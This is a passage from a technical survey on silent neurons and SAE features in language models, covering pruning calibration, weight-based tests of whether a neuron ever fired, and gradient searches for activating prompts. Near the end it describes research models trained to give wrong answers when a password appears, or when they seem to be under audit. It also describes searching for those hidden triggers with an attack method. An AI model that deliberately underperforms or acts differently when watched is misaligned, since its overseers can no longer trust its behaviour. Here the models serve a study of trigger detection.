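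### Pruning with different calibration text

People who prune language models face the same question. They usually run the model on a small sample of text, called calibration text, score each neuron or weight, and remove those with the lowest scores. A neuron that is silent on this text is an obvious candidate for removal.

Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, tested how much neuron importance scores depend on the text by ranking the neurons in each layer on two samples of text and comparing the rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.98 when both samples came from the same dataset. It fell to 0.62 when one came from WikiText2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the other from PTB, which is mostly newspaper text. Some neurons kept almost the same rank while others moved a long way. Since two samples from the same dataset gave nearly identical rankings, the shift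 comes from the kind of text and not from the small size of the samples. Both datasets are in English, so even a change from encyclopedia to newspaper text can change which neurons look unimportant.

The paper's pruning method accounts for this by grouping neurons that behave similarly across the two datasets. On LLaMA2-7B, it kept more of the stable neurons than an existing method did, and 35% of the most changeable ones instead of 44%. Accuracy on general benchmarks improved, by nearly 5 points when the method removed half the model. That is a good trade for general use, but the most changeable neurons probably include specialists, and an average over general benchmarks gives little weight to their specialities.

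Wanda, a widely used pruning method, shows most clearly how silence leads to removal. It scores each weight as

score = |weight| × (size of the input that the weight multiplies, over the calibration text)

Wanda scores each of a neuron's output weights by multiplying the weight's magnitude by the norm of the neuron's output on the calibration text. If a ReLU neuron is silent on that text, all its output weights score zero, however large they are, and Wanda removes them first. A neuron that fires only on code would therefore lose its output weights if the calibration text contained no code. In models with smoother activation functions, the scores are small instead of zero.

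Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, used Wanda to remove half the weights from four models, with calibration text from code, mathematics, commonsense reasoning or translation. For every task, the best pruned model was calibrated on text that matched the task, never on C4, a large collection of English web text. C4 was only one of 13 calibration sets, so it would have lost most comparisons anyway, but the consistent success of matching text is harder to explain by chance. Accuracy on commonsense reasoning, however, hardly depended on the calibration text. Wanda removes single weights, so these results show that different text makes different weights look important, but are only indirect evidence that the same is true of whole neurons.

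Other work also found that the effect varies by task. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found that C4 reliably gives sound pruned models but is not the best calibration text. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that the choice of calibration text matters a good deal for sentiment classification and some question answering, and much less for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

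*CASS* (2026), which proposes a way of merging models, compares neurons more directly. For each of several tasks, it selects the 20% of neurons that contribute most in each layer of a small Qwen2.5 model, and finds that these sets generally overlap little. For comparison, two random sets of that size would share about 11% of their combined members. A neuron outside the top 20% for a task may still fire on it often, so low overlap doesn't mean that the neurons outside a task's set are silent on that task.

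Some evidence points the other way. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) found that the multilingual model Aya-23-8B scored almost the same whether its calibration text covered five languages or seven, with differences of about 1 point at most. This is a weak test, because five languages may already cover most of what seven do. Similar scores also don't show that pruning removed the same parts of the model in both cases.

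## Do a neuron's weights show whether it was silent throughout training?

The samples used to test neurons are much smaller than the text that trained the models. OPT's training data was 9,000 times the size of Voita and colleagues' sample. The Pythia models, a family of open language models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026). The main training phase of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model covered about 4 trillion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). If a neuron were silent on 4 trillion independent tokens, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its firing rate below one in a trillion.

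Nobody stores every activation during a run of that size. But training changes a ReLU neuron's weights only when the neuron fires, so a neuron that never fired should still have its starting weights, apart from predictable shrinkage.

### Why a silent neuron's weights only shrink

Training adjusts a neuron's input weights w, its bias b and its output weights v. The gradient for an input weight is again (∂L/∂a) · [z > 0] · xᵢ, where L is the model's error. With r standing for the residual stream just after the block, the other two are

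gradient for b = (∂L/∂a) · [z > 0]

gradient for vⱼ = a · (∂L/∂rⱼ)

If the neuron is silent on a token, both [z > 0] and a are zero, so all three gradients are exactly zero. Their sum over any number of silent tokens is also zero. The same is true for all the weights of a gated neuron whose ReLU gate is closed.

That leaves weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step to stop them growing too large. The common optimizer AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient, and makes its gradient-based change separately. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1,

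factor per step = 1 − 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.99999

factor after 100,000 steps = 0.99999^100,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

A weight of 0.02 becomes 0.0074 and a weight of −0.05 becomes −0.018. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the weight vector keeps its direction and ends up at 37% of its starting length. If the learning rate varies during training, as it usually does, the factor is about e^(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + …)). If the rate falls steadily from 0.0001 to zero over the same 100,000 steps, the weight vector keeps 61% of its length.

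Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, derive this result for networks with one hidden layer. They also trained 200 ReLU neurons on four data points for 80,000 steps. The neurons that fired gathered around a few directions, while the dead ones stayed scattered and shrank towards zero. The experiment is very small, but the argument relies only on the gradient being zero, so it applies to networks of any size.

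The answer depends on the optimizer. In the older version of Adam, weight decay is added to the gradient, which Adam then rescales separately for each weight. Each weight of a silent neuron therefore moves towards zero by about the same amount per step, so the smallest weights reach zero first and the direction of the weight vector changes.

### Comparing a neuron with its starting weights

If the developers have published the initial weights, this suggests a simple test. A neuron that never fired in training should meet two conditions:

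- the cosine similarity between its final and initial weights is 1, apart from rounding, for both the input and the output weights
- its length has shrunk by the factor that the learning rates and decay coefficient predict

A match is very unlikely to arise by chance. Two unrelated random vectors with 2,048 entries, the size in one of the Pythia models, have a cosine similarity of zero, give or take about 0.02.

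The output weights matter because a neuron can fire without its input weights changing. If its output weights are zero when it fires, its input weights get no gradient, but its output weights do and start to change. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) warns that tests based on gradients can confuse dead neurons, which always output zero, with frozen ones, which merely get no updates.

The test can be very sensitive. Adam and AdamW divide each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. After a long silence that size is zero, so with the usual settings a single firing can move a weight by about 30 times the learning rate, or 0.003 here, compared with a typical starting weight of around 0.02. The change is smaller if the gradient is tiny compared with the constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, as can easily happen when one token's gradient is averaged over a batch of millions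 of tokens.

However, few neurons would probably pass a comparison with their initial weights. With random weights and no bias, a neuron fires on about half of all tokens unless its inputs have a large constant part. The formula Φ(−C/γ) from Simon and colleagues gives the share of such neurons that are silent on N inputs, which for 300 billion inputs is about 0.03% at γ = 2 and 8% at γ = 5. Most dead neurons therefore probably fired early in training and died later, which fits the early jump in inactive neurons that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

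Later checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, can detect these neurons. If a neuron last fired at step 40,000, its weights have turned away from their starting direction, but they stop turning soon after that step. (Adam keeps moving them briefly, since it averages over recent gradients.)

| Neuron's history | Direction compared with step 0 | Direction between two late checkpoints |
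|---|---|---|
| Never fired | Same | Same |
| Fired early, then died | Different | Same |
| Fires rarely throughout | Different | Different if it fired in between |

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists 154 checkpoints for Pythia-1.4B: the untrained network, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each 1,000-step interval covers about 2.1 billion tokens, so a neuron whose direction stays fixed through one interval has passed a test for being dead on a hundred times as many tokens as the OPT test used. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also uses step-0 checkpoints for GPT-2 and OLMo 3. OLMo-2's first public checkpoint comes after a billion tokens, which is early enough for most purposes.

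None of these models uses plain ReLU. Pythia and GPT-2 use GELU, and the OLMo models use gates with SiLU, so their silent neurons don't get gradients of exactly zero. Nobody appears to have published the full test on a language model's neurons. An early related study, *DeepTracker* (2018), presented a tool for visualising how image classifiers train and found filters (neurons that scan the whole image) whose weights never changed. With weight decay, a dead filter's weights should have shrunk, so these filters could have been dead throughout training only if there was no decay.

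### What unchanged weights would establish

A neuron that passed the comparison with step 0 would have been silent on every training token when the model processed it. This is slightly weaker than silence on the whole training set in the finished model, because the layers below kept changing, and a token from step 5,000 went through the network as it was then. Only the last part of training tests something close to the finished network, but in Pythia, silence over even the last 1,000 steps puts an upper bound of about 1.4 in a billion on the neuron's firing rate.

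The result would also help to choose between Voita and colleagues' two explanations for OPT's dead neurons. A neuron that had learned to detect a rare pattern in the training data must have fired on it, which would have changed its weights. If a neuron's weights still point in their starting direction, it has learned nothing, so deleting it can't remove anything learned in training.

A neuron that was silent throughout training could still fire on other inputs. If its bias shrinks with its weights, the pre-activation on any given vector shrinks to 37% of its original value but keeps its sign, so the neuron would fire on the same vectors as at the start, only more weakly. Its output and output weights both shrink to 37%, leaving about 14% of the original effect. An unfamiliar script or a glitch token might produce a vector on the firing side, and the neuron would then add a small, essentially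 random vector to the residual stream. Ruling that out requires bounds calculated from the weights of the layers that feed the neuron.

### Comparing the two halves of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many researchers start each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector. If a feature never activates, neither vector should change direction, so the two should still point the same way. Researchers can check this without the initial weights.

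In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) plotted the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder and decoder in SAEs for the small GPT-2 model and found a separate peak at 0.9. The features in this peak were almost exactly those that never activated above 3 on their test set.

This is promising evidence, but the features called "dead" here are weak rather than silent. The similarity also peaks at 0.9, which means the two vectors are about 26 degrees apart. The similarity would be 1 if the features had never activated, so most of them probably received some updates, either early in training or from occasional weak activations.

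Dooms and Wilhelm checked the high-similarity group in four ways. Nearly all of its features had a top activation below 3, were rarely among the 30 largest activations, and were unlike any feature in an older public SAE, and many were hard to interpret by hand. The first check uses the same measurement that defined the dead features, and the others suggest that the features are useless rather than silent. Dooms and Wilhelm don't count the exceptions, and they give the layer as 5 in the text but 8 in the chart's caption. No other group appears to have checked the match.

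The training method also helped preserve the trace. Dooms and Wilhelm did not use resampling or "ghost gradients", which revive dead features by changing their weights. Gao and colleagues' extra training signal for dead features would also erase the trace. They found that this signal and the copied start together account for most of their reduction in dead features.

Live features can also have high similarity. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.8 in the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and a much lower average in Llama Scope. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average of 0.57, with higher values for features that point away from all the others. A feature with no close neighbours can use nearly the same direction to detect a pattern and to write it. A cutoff that works for one SAE may therefore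 label many live features in another as dead.

### Live features near their starting weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) make the most direct recent comparison with saved starting weights in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is like an SAE, except that it learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about 262,000 features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and saved the weights at step 0.

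Features that had learned to copy a single neuron of the model had turned almost completely away from their starting directions. In transcoders that keep only the 64 largest activations, the other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting weights, and many were above 0.8. In transcoders where each feature has its own threshold, most live features had turned a long way, but dead features were spread evenly over the whole range of similarities. If that range runs from 0 to 1, a cutoff of 0.9 would find only about a tenth of the dead features. The rest must have received updates before they died.

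Features can also work well while staying close to where they started. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder vectors had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. One such SAE explained 79% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 85% for the unrestricted version. When the encoder vectors were frozen, only about 1% of features were dead. Frozen vectors always match their starting values, so comparing the two would not reveal that almost all of these features fire.

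Very wide networks with large starting weights can fit their data while each neuron's weights barely change, which Xu and colleagues describe as the lazy regime. A neuron with a similarity of 0.99 could therefore have been active during training, so the test should require a similarity of 1, up to rounding, along with the predicted length.

### Smooth activation functions

With GELU or SiLU, the slope of the activation function replaces [z > 0] in the gradient formulas. At z = −5, the slope is about −0.000007 for GELU and −0.027 for SiLU. A neuron at this z may count as silent under most thresholds, but its weights still get a gradient. Because Adam rescales gradients, even a tiny one can produce updates of ordinary size, so the weights of a nearly silent neuron may change a great deal.

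Muon does not rescale each weight separately. *Aurora* shows that neurons with very small gradients usually get very small updates under Muon, so their weights should stay closer to their initial values. *Aurora*'s leverage test is based on this relationship between gradients and updates. Some useful parts of a network also get small updates for a while, so *Aurora* follows gradients and updates throughout training to distinguish dead neurons from live ones.

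The difference between flat and smooth functions can decide whether a network learns. In one experiment in *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026), the inputs to the model's attention gates, which control how much one token takes from another, could not exceed −1.27. Gates that are flat below zero gave zero output and zero gradient for every parameter, and the model's accuracy stayed at chance. Sigmoid gates, whose slope is never zero, didn't have this problem.

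### Biases and missing starting weights

Developers often exempt biases from weight decay, although Xu and colleagues didn't in their transformer experiment. If the bias starts at zero, the exemption makes no difference to a silent neuron. If it starts above zero and stays fixed, shrinking the weights can make the neuron active. Suppose b = 1 and w · x always lies between −6 and −2, so that z is at most −1. When the weights have shrunk to 37% of their original size, w · x can reach −0.74, and z = 0.26. With a fixed negative bias, shrinking the weights makes the neuron harder to activate.

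Biases can also help when the initial weights are unknown. They usually start at zero, and a neuron that never fired during training would still have a bias of exactly zero, which is very unlikely for a neuron that has trained. But many newer models have no biases.

The distribution of a neuron's weights is another possible clue. If the starting weights were random draws from a normal distribution, never-trained neurons should still look like such draws, only smaller. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* reports that Pythia's weights quickly moved from a normal distribution to one with many more extreme values. That finding describes the weights as a whole, and some trained neurons may still look normal. The length of each neuron's weight vector would be a better clue. With 2,048 weights each, never-trained neurons should all have the same length, give or take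 1.6%, and would form a narrow peak in a chart of lengths. A short weight vector alone is weak evidence, because Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* found that weights in the OLMo models shrank overall during training.

### Fine-tuning

Many public models have been fine-tuned on new data, such as example conversations. This can activate a neuron that was silent in the main run, and its weights will then no longer match the prediction. The last checkpoint before fine-tuning is therefore the right one for testing whether a neuron was silent in the main run. Later checkpoints can then show which neurons the new data activated. This should be possible for OLMo 3, since *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* lists checkpoints for three successive stages of its training.

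A neuron can also fire during fine-tuning and end up with the same weights as if it had been silent. Developers often score only the model's replies and ignore its predictions within the user's messages. A last-layer neuron's output at one token affects only the prediction made at that token, so a last-layer neuron that fires only inside user messages would get no gradient.

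## Can a deliberate search find an input that activates a silent unit?

An input that makes a unit fire proves that the unit isn't dead on all inputs. Finding one in ordinary text can take billions of tokens, so several groups have built inputs to activate a chosen unit. Most worked on SAE features or on units that were already active, so their results apply only indirectly to silent neurons.

### Reviving dead features in Gemma

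Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They sampled 1,850 SAE features that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, classified as dead. The features came from SAEs for Google's language model Gemma-2 2B, some of which read the residual stream while others work on feed-forward (MLP) blocks. The sample was meant to cover both types of SAE and all layers equally.

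Nobody has an activating example for a dead feature, but the SAE's weights still contain its decoder vector v. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this vector to work out which tokens the feature would promote or suppress. Their first method, VocabProj, calculates

scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

where W is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into one score per token. Their second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

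They then tried these tokens as inputs, reasoning that a feature may respond to the concepts it promotes or suppresses. This is plausible for many features. Among 100 features they compared by hand, the promoted tokens were very similar to the activating tokens in 41 and had no clear relation to them in 13.

For each feature, they had the language model Gemini write 150 sentences that seemed likely to activate it. They also made 1,450 prompts that start with the begin-of-text token and continue with tokens from the lists.

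| What follows the begin-of-text token | Prompts per feature |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 400 |
| 2 random tokens from the lists | 250 |
| 3 random tokens | 250 |
| 5 random tokens | 200 |
| 12 random tokens | 200 |
| 25 random tokens | 100 |
| 32 random tokens | 50 |

(The paper gives one prompt per token for the first row, and 400 is what remains of the 1,450.)

A feature counted as revived if any prompt activated it. The prompts revived 85 of the MLP features (9.1%) and 491 of the residual-stream features (62%), or 576 in all. Of these, 423 (73%) needed only the begin-of-text token and one other token. Another 70 (12%) fired on a sentence written by Gemini, and the remaining 83 presumably needed a longer combination of tokens.

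One revived feature, in layer 23, promoted words about games and players. It fired on "Player Agency: Choices and consequences, branching narratives", which could appear in an ordinary article about game design. The feature was evidently not dead on English text, so the "dead" label must reflect what the test sample happened to contain.

The percentages don't match the stated sample, though. If 85 features are 9.1% of the MLP group, that group had about 934 features, and if 491 are 62% of the residual-stream group, that group had about 792. The total would be about 1,726, roughly 120 fewer than the stated 1,850. If the 1,850 were split evenly, each group would have 925 features, and the residual-stream rate would be 53% instead of 62%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The overall rate changes little, from 31% of the stated sample to 33% of the implied one.

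### How much text was behind the label?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the "dead" label from Neuronpedia and don't say which data or how many tokens it was based on. In a separate calculation of computing requirements, they give Neuronpedia's usual sample as 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. That is about a sixth as much text as Voita and colleagues used to test OPT.

If the label came from a sample of that size, the rule of three puts the upper bound on a silent feature's firing rate at about one in a million tokens. Google trained the smaller residual-stream SAEs on more than 4 billion tokens, according to *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding inputs that activate chosen features. A feature firing at that rate would have fired almost 4,000 times in that much text, so many of the 1,850 features may have been rarely active rather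 than dead.

Still, chance alone would not have revived so many rare features. The prompts for each feature total roughly 11,000 tokens, assuming about a dozen per written sentence. A feature at the bound has a 1% chance of firing in 11,000 tokens of ordinary text, so we would expect about 19 of the 1,850 features to revive, but 576 did. Either the choice of tokens helped a great deal, or these unusual prompts activate far more features than ordinary text does.

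### Does the start of the text explain the successes?

Most of the successful prompts were only two tokens long, and models process the start of a text unusually. The vector there can be much larger than at later positions, as it is for LLaMA-2's first token. A feature might therefore fire because of a token's position rather than its meaning.

If a feature fires on the begin-of-text token, its activation there never varies, so every prompt would revive it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't say whether they ignored this position. If most of the 576 features were like this, we would expect them to fire on the written sentences too, but only 70 did. This reasoning fails if the sentences lacked the token, or if the team recorded only one successful prompt per feature.

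The other possibility is that the second token has an unusual vector because only the begin-of-text token comes before it. This could help explain why residual-stream features revived so much more often than MLP features, since residual-stream SAEs read the running total that contains any oversized vector. A competing explanation is that the tokens a feature promotes are a better guide to its inputs in the residual stream than in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, VocabProj descriptions correctly predicted what activates a feature for 24% of residual-stream features but only 6% of MLP features.

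Putting randomly chosen tokens after the begin-of-text token would be a simple control to help separate the two explanations. If this revived nearly as many features, the choice of tokens would explain little of the effect. The paper reports no such control.

Even if position explains many successes, the features are not dead on all inputs, and some may fire on ordinary documents. A feature that fires on the begin-of-text token followed by "players" also fires on the first word of every document that starts with "players", if the document is fed in with that token. Neuronpedia's sample would test this position poorly because it has only 25,000 sequences, so at most a tenth of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens can appear as first words. A word that starts one sequence in 100,000 has a 78% chance of never appearing in first position in the sample.

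### Improving a prompt step by step

VocabProj depends on a link between what a unit writes and what it reads. A more general method starts with any input and keeps changing it to raise the unit's activation. Researchers have used this method, called activation maximisation, on image classifiers since 2009. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the basic step as

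x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a the unit's activation and ε a small number. The gradient ∂a/∂x gives the direction in which to change each pixel. More recent work, such as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, extends the method to the middle layers of newer image models, but doesn't look at silent units.

Text is harder to change in small steps, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". In *Greedy Coordinate Gradient*, a method for attacking chat models, the gradient only suggests which tokens to swap, and the search then tests the swaps. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adapted this method to neurons and added a preference for natural text. For a prompt t of n tokens, they maximise

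L(t) = f(t) − λ · (average surprise of the tokens in t)

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation, and the average surprise (cross-entropy) is low when a language model predicts the text well. A larger λ gives more natural prompts and usually weaker activations.

The search works as follows.

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each, and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of L for every possible token at every position. This takes one backward pass through the model and estimates how much each swap would help.
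3. At each position, keep the 512 most promising tokens. Make 32 new versions of each prompt by swapping one randomly chosen position for one of these.
4. Run all 256 new prompts through the model. For each value of λ, keep the prompt with the highest L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a random λ, keep only the prompt that is best for it and discard the others.

Step 4 is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while swapping a token is a big one, so an estimate from step 2 can be badly wrong. Step 5 restarts the search because it often gets stuck on a prompt that no single swap can improve.

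Thompson and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-12B. One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". They compared the prompts from the search with the neuron's 64 strongest examples among 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. At an average surprise of 4, close to the 3.7 that is typical of 12-token extracts from the Pile, the search found prompts with activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the dataset examples. It also found triggers that are rare in ordinary text, such as the misspelling "exmaple". For a neuron in layer 3, the search also exceeded the strongest dataset example, which had an activation of 4.6.

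Both neurons were already active, so these results show that the search can make an active neuron more active, but not that it can get a silent neuron over its threshold.

The search's advantage over scanning a dataset also depends on how natural the prompt has to be. In another test, Thompson and colleagues took 50 random directions at each of seven layers and searched for prompts whose vectors pointed as far as possible in each one. With no limit on surprise, the search beat a scan of 100 million tokens. When they kept only prompts with an average surprise below 6, the scan did slightly better. A search with no limit on surprise is therefore a good test of whether a neuron is dead on all inputs, but scanning ordinary text may be just as good for testing whether it is dead on the training distribution.

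Later work has raised activations further. Graham and colleagues tried two changes to the method on SAE features, both of which let several tokens change at once. In one, GPT-4o suggests new prompts every 50 rounds, based on the current ones. In the other, a gap-filling model rewrites most of the prompt every 15 rounds, keeping some of the most activating tokens. On about 100 Gemma features, the original method reached on average 3.1 times the strongest activation found in a text collection, and the gap-filling version reached 3.8 times.

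But Graham and colleagues left out every feature that fired on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, to keep features that never fire from confusing the results. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this kind of search on neurons that were silent on a large text sample.

### A silent ReLU neuron gives the search nothing to follow

Applied unchanged to a silent ReLU neuron, the method would fail at step 2. If z is the pre-activation and e the vector that represents one of the prompt's tokens, the gradient of the output is

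∂a/∂e = [z > 0] · ∂z/∂e

As in training, the factor [z > 0] makes this zero for a silent neuron at every token and position, so the gradient doesn't favor any swap over another. Step 4 doesn't help either, because the neuron outputs zero on all 256 prompts unless one happens to make it fire. Only the surprise term is left in L, so the search would produce more and more natural text without getting closer to activating the neuron.

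The remedy is to maximise the pre-activation z, whose gradient ∂z/∂e is usually not zero. For the neuron from the beginning, z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3. Its output is 0 on the five silent inputs, but z ranges from −6 to −1 and is highest at (1, 0). The gradient of z is (2, −1), so raising x₁ or lowering x₂ increases z. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 gives the input (2, 0), where z = 1 and the neuron fires.

At z = −5, the output of a GELU or SiLU neuron is slightly negative and gets closer to zero as z falls, so a search that maximised the output would push z down, away from firing. This is another reason to maximise the pre-activation instead. For a gated neuron, the right target is the weighted sum inside the gate. For an SAE that keeps only its k largest activations, it is the feature's pre-activation minus the k-th largest.

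Using z also changes how the surprise penalty works. Thompson and colleagues chose their values of λ for activations on about the same scale as the surprise. If a neuron's pre-activation varies between −60 and −20, those values would hardly make the prompts more natural, so it would be sensible to rescale z first.

### Only real tokens count

Some studies search over vectors, which is much easier than searching over tokens. The result can be misleading because the vector may not correspond to any text.

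In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) studied 924 units from the 12 layers of BERT. These units are entries in the vectors that the feed-forward blocks output, not the hidden neurons inside the blocks. The researchers gave the model each of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary on its own and recorded each unit's activation. For each unit, they then used gradients to search for the weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary that activated it most.

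The best mixtures gave an average activation of 42.5, and the best real words gave 1.3. The mixtures' vectors were only about 30% longer than the words' vectors, so length can't account for most of this gap. They also pointed in quite different directions from any real word, and their average cosine similarity to the closest one was 0.12. If one of these units fired only above 10, a typical mixture would make it fire, but a typical best word would leave it far below the threshold. Baeumel and colleagues did not test longer texts, which might do better than single words.

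A search over the vectors inside the model would be even less informative, because it could succeed for any neuron with non-zero weights. A search should therefore end by running the final tokens through the whole model to check that the neuron fires.

Anyone can type a nonsensical token sequence, however, so one that makes a neuron fire does show that the neuron isn't dead on all inputs. Nonsense also seems to activate different neurons from ordinary language. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared three kinds of prompt meant to make OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b recall facts. People wrote the first kind, an algorithm chose tokens for the second, and another algorithm chose vectors that need not match any token for the third.

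On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between the neurons activated by two prompts was 33 to 66 when the prompts were of the same kind and 13 to 26 when they were of different kinds. In OPT-1.3b, both kinds of machine-made prompt strongly activated more first-layer neurons than human prompts did. OPT's silent neurons are in its early layers, so nonsense prompts might well activate some of them.

Kervadec and colleagues did not test whether machine-made prompts activate silent neurons, and their other results make this less likely. They identified the neurons typical of these prompts and looked for the tokens in Wikipedia text that activated them most. For prompts built from algorithm-chosen tokens, many of the Wikipedia tokens were programming terms and special symbols. These neurons seem to respond to unusual text that a varied sample would contain.

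### What does a failed search show?

If a search finds no input that makes a neuron fire, either no such input exists or the search missed it. We can estimate how often searches miss by testing them on neurons that are known to fire on some input.

Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the layer-10 neuron, changing only the random starting prompts. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. If the neuron's bias were 9 lower, it would fire only on inputs that now activate it above 9. The best run would have found such an input, while the worst would have ended 6.6 short. Someone who did only the worst run could easily have concluded that the neuron was dead.

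A failed search is more informative for image models. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random starting images often end at similar images, so another run would probably add little, though all the runs may have settled on the same good image and missed a better one. An unconstrained search tends to produce unrecognizable noise. Noise that activates a unit is enough to show that the unit is not dead on all inputs, but to learn whether realistic images activate it, one has to restrict the search to them. One method does this by searching over the inputs of a second network that generates realistic images.

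Graham and colleagues tested text searches on models with a known trigger. They trained Gemma models to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a password of one, two or three tokens appeared, then searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. Thompson and colleagues' search found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, and the older attack method found it in 2.5%. Neither method found a longer password. These figures are rough because they come from only about 50 prompts per method. At a success rate of 5.1%, 58 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of finding the password.

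The longer passwords were harder because one correct token out of three had no effect on the model's answers, so the search had no sign of progress. A silent neuron is probably an easier target, since its pre-activation can rise gradually as more of the right tokens appear. Some evidence for this comes from Graham and colleagues, who trained a simple detector on the internal activations of a different model, one that gives wrong answers when it appears to be under audit. When they searched for prompts that raised the detector's value, nearly all the resulting prompts triggered wrong answers. But they needed examples of the trigger to train the detector. A neuron that responds only to an exact three-token sequence, like some that Voita and colleagues found, could still be as hard to activate as the long passwords.

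By the rule of three, if 60 runs of a search all fail to activate a neuron, the next run probably has less than about a 5% chance of success. This bound applies to the method's success rate with that neuron and doesn't limit how many inputs could make the neuron fire.

Failing to activate silent neurons is more informative if the same search is also run on live neurons as a control. The controls could be neurons that fire on only a handful of tokens in a large sample, with the search starting from prompts on which they are silent. Suppose the search activates 80% of the controls and none of the silent neurons. If two of the silent neurons were like the controls, the search would miss both only 4% of the time, so probably at most one is. If the search activates only 5.1% of the controls, as many as 57 such neurons could have escaped it. The conclusion covers only silent neurons that are about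 as hard to activate as the controls, and the actual silent neurons may well be harder.

Time also limits these searches. One run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor and tested about 920,000 tokens. At that speed, one run for each of the 25,800 silent neurons in one of OPT-66b's layers would take 60 days, and 60 runs for each would take almost ten years. A text sample tests all neurons at once, so one run for each of more than about 540 neurons processes more tokens than a single scan of 500 million tokens.

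### Trying every single token

We can test every very short prompt, so no search is necessary for them. OPT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens. Running the begin-of-text token followed by each of them takes about 100,000 tokens of text, or 0.5% of the sample that Voita and colleagues used, and tests every neuron in the model.

An obvious next step for Gemma would be to test each of its roughly 256,000 tokens individually. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried about 400 single tokens per feature, and most of their successes came from these. Testing every token would take far fewer runs than the almost 3 million prompts they used for 1,850 features. It would also provide the missing control, by showing how many tokens revive each feature and whether those tokens are related to the ones the feature promotes.

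If a ReLU neuron stays silent throughout this scan, no single token after the begin-of-text token can activate it, whereas a failed search doesn't rule out an activating input. The scan would have found the one-token password that the gradient search missed 95% of the time. It should also find most token detectors, unless they need a particular position or context.

Scanning quickly becomes impractical for longer prompts. OPT has about 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts, and testing them all would take a lot of compute but is possible. Testing every three-token prompt would take 50,000 times as many runs. A reasonable procedure would be to scan all the single tokens first, then start a gradient search over longer prompts from the tokens that gave the highest pre-activations. A neuron whose best single token gives z = −0.3 is a much better candidate for this search than one that never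 gets above −20.

### Neuron coverage in software testing

Software testers run a similar search. They often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during at least one test. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to neural networks by defining neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. With the threshold at zero, the uncovered neurons are the ones that are dead on those inputs.

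*DeepXplore* uses gradients to change inputs with two aims. The changed input should make several networks for the same task disagree, which suggests that at least one is wrong, and it should activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The second aim is activation maximisation for silent neurons, so it has the same problem with zero gradients if the target is a ReLU output.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed existing attack methods so that they also increased neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer errors, looked less natural and favoured some output classes over others. This is a strong objection to using coverage to measure test quality, but it matters less for deciding whether a neuron is dead. A neuron that fires on an unnatural image is not dead on all inputs, whether or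 not the image reveals an error.

A neuron that fires only on unnatural images may still be silent on every realistic one, so coverage is limited as evidence about ordinary use. Full coverage may also be impossible. Some programs contain code that no input can reach, so when testers find a line that never runs, they try to work out whether it is unreachable or their tests are too weak. Similarly, when no search has activated a neuron, it may be that no input can, or that the searches were too weak.

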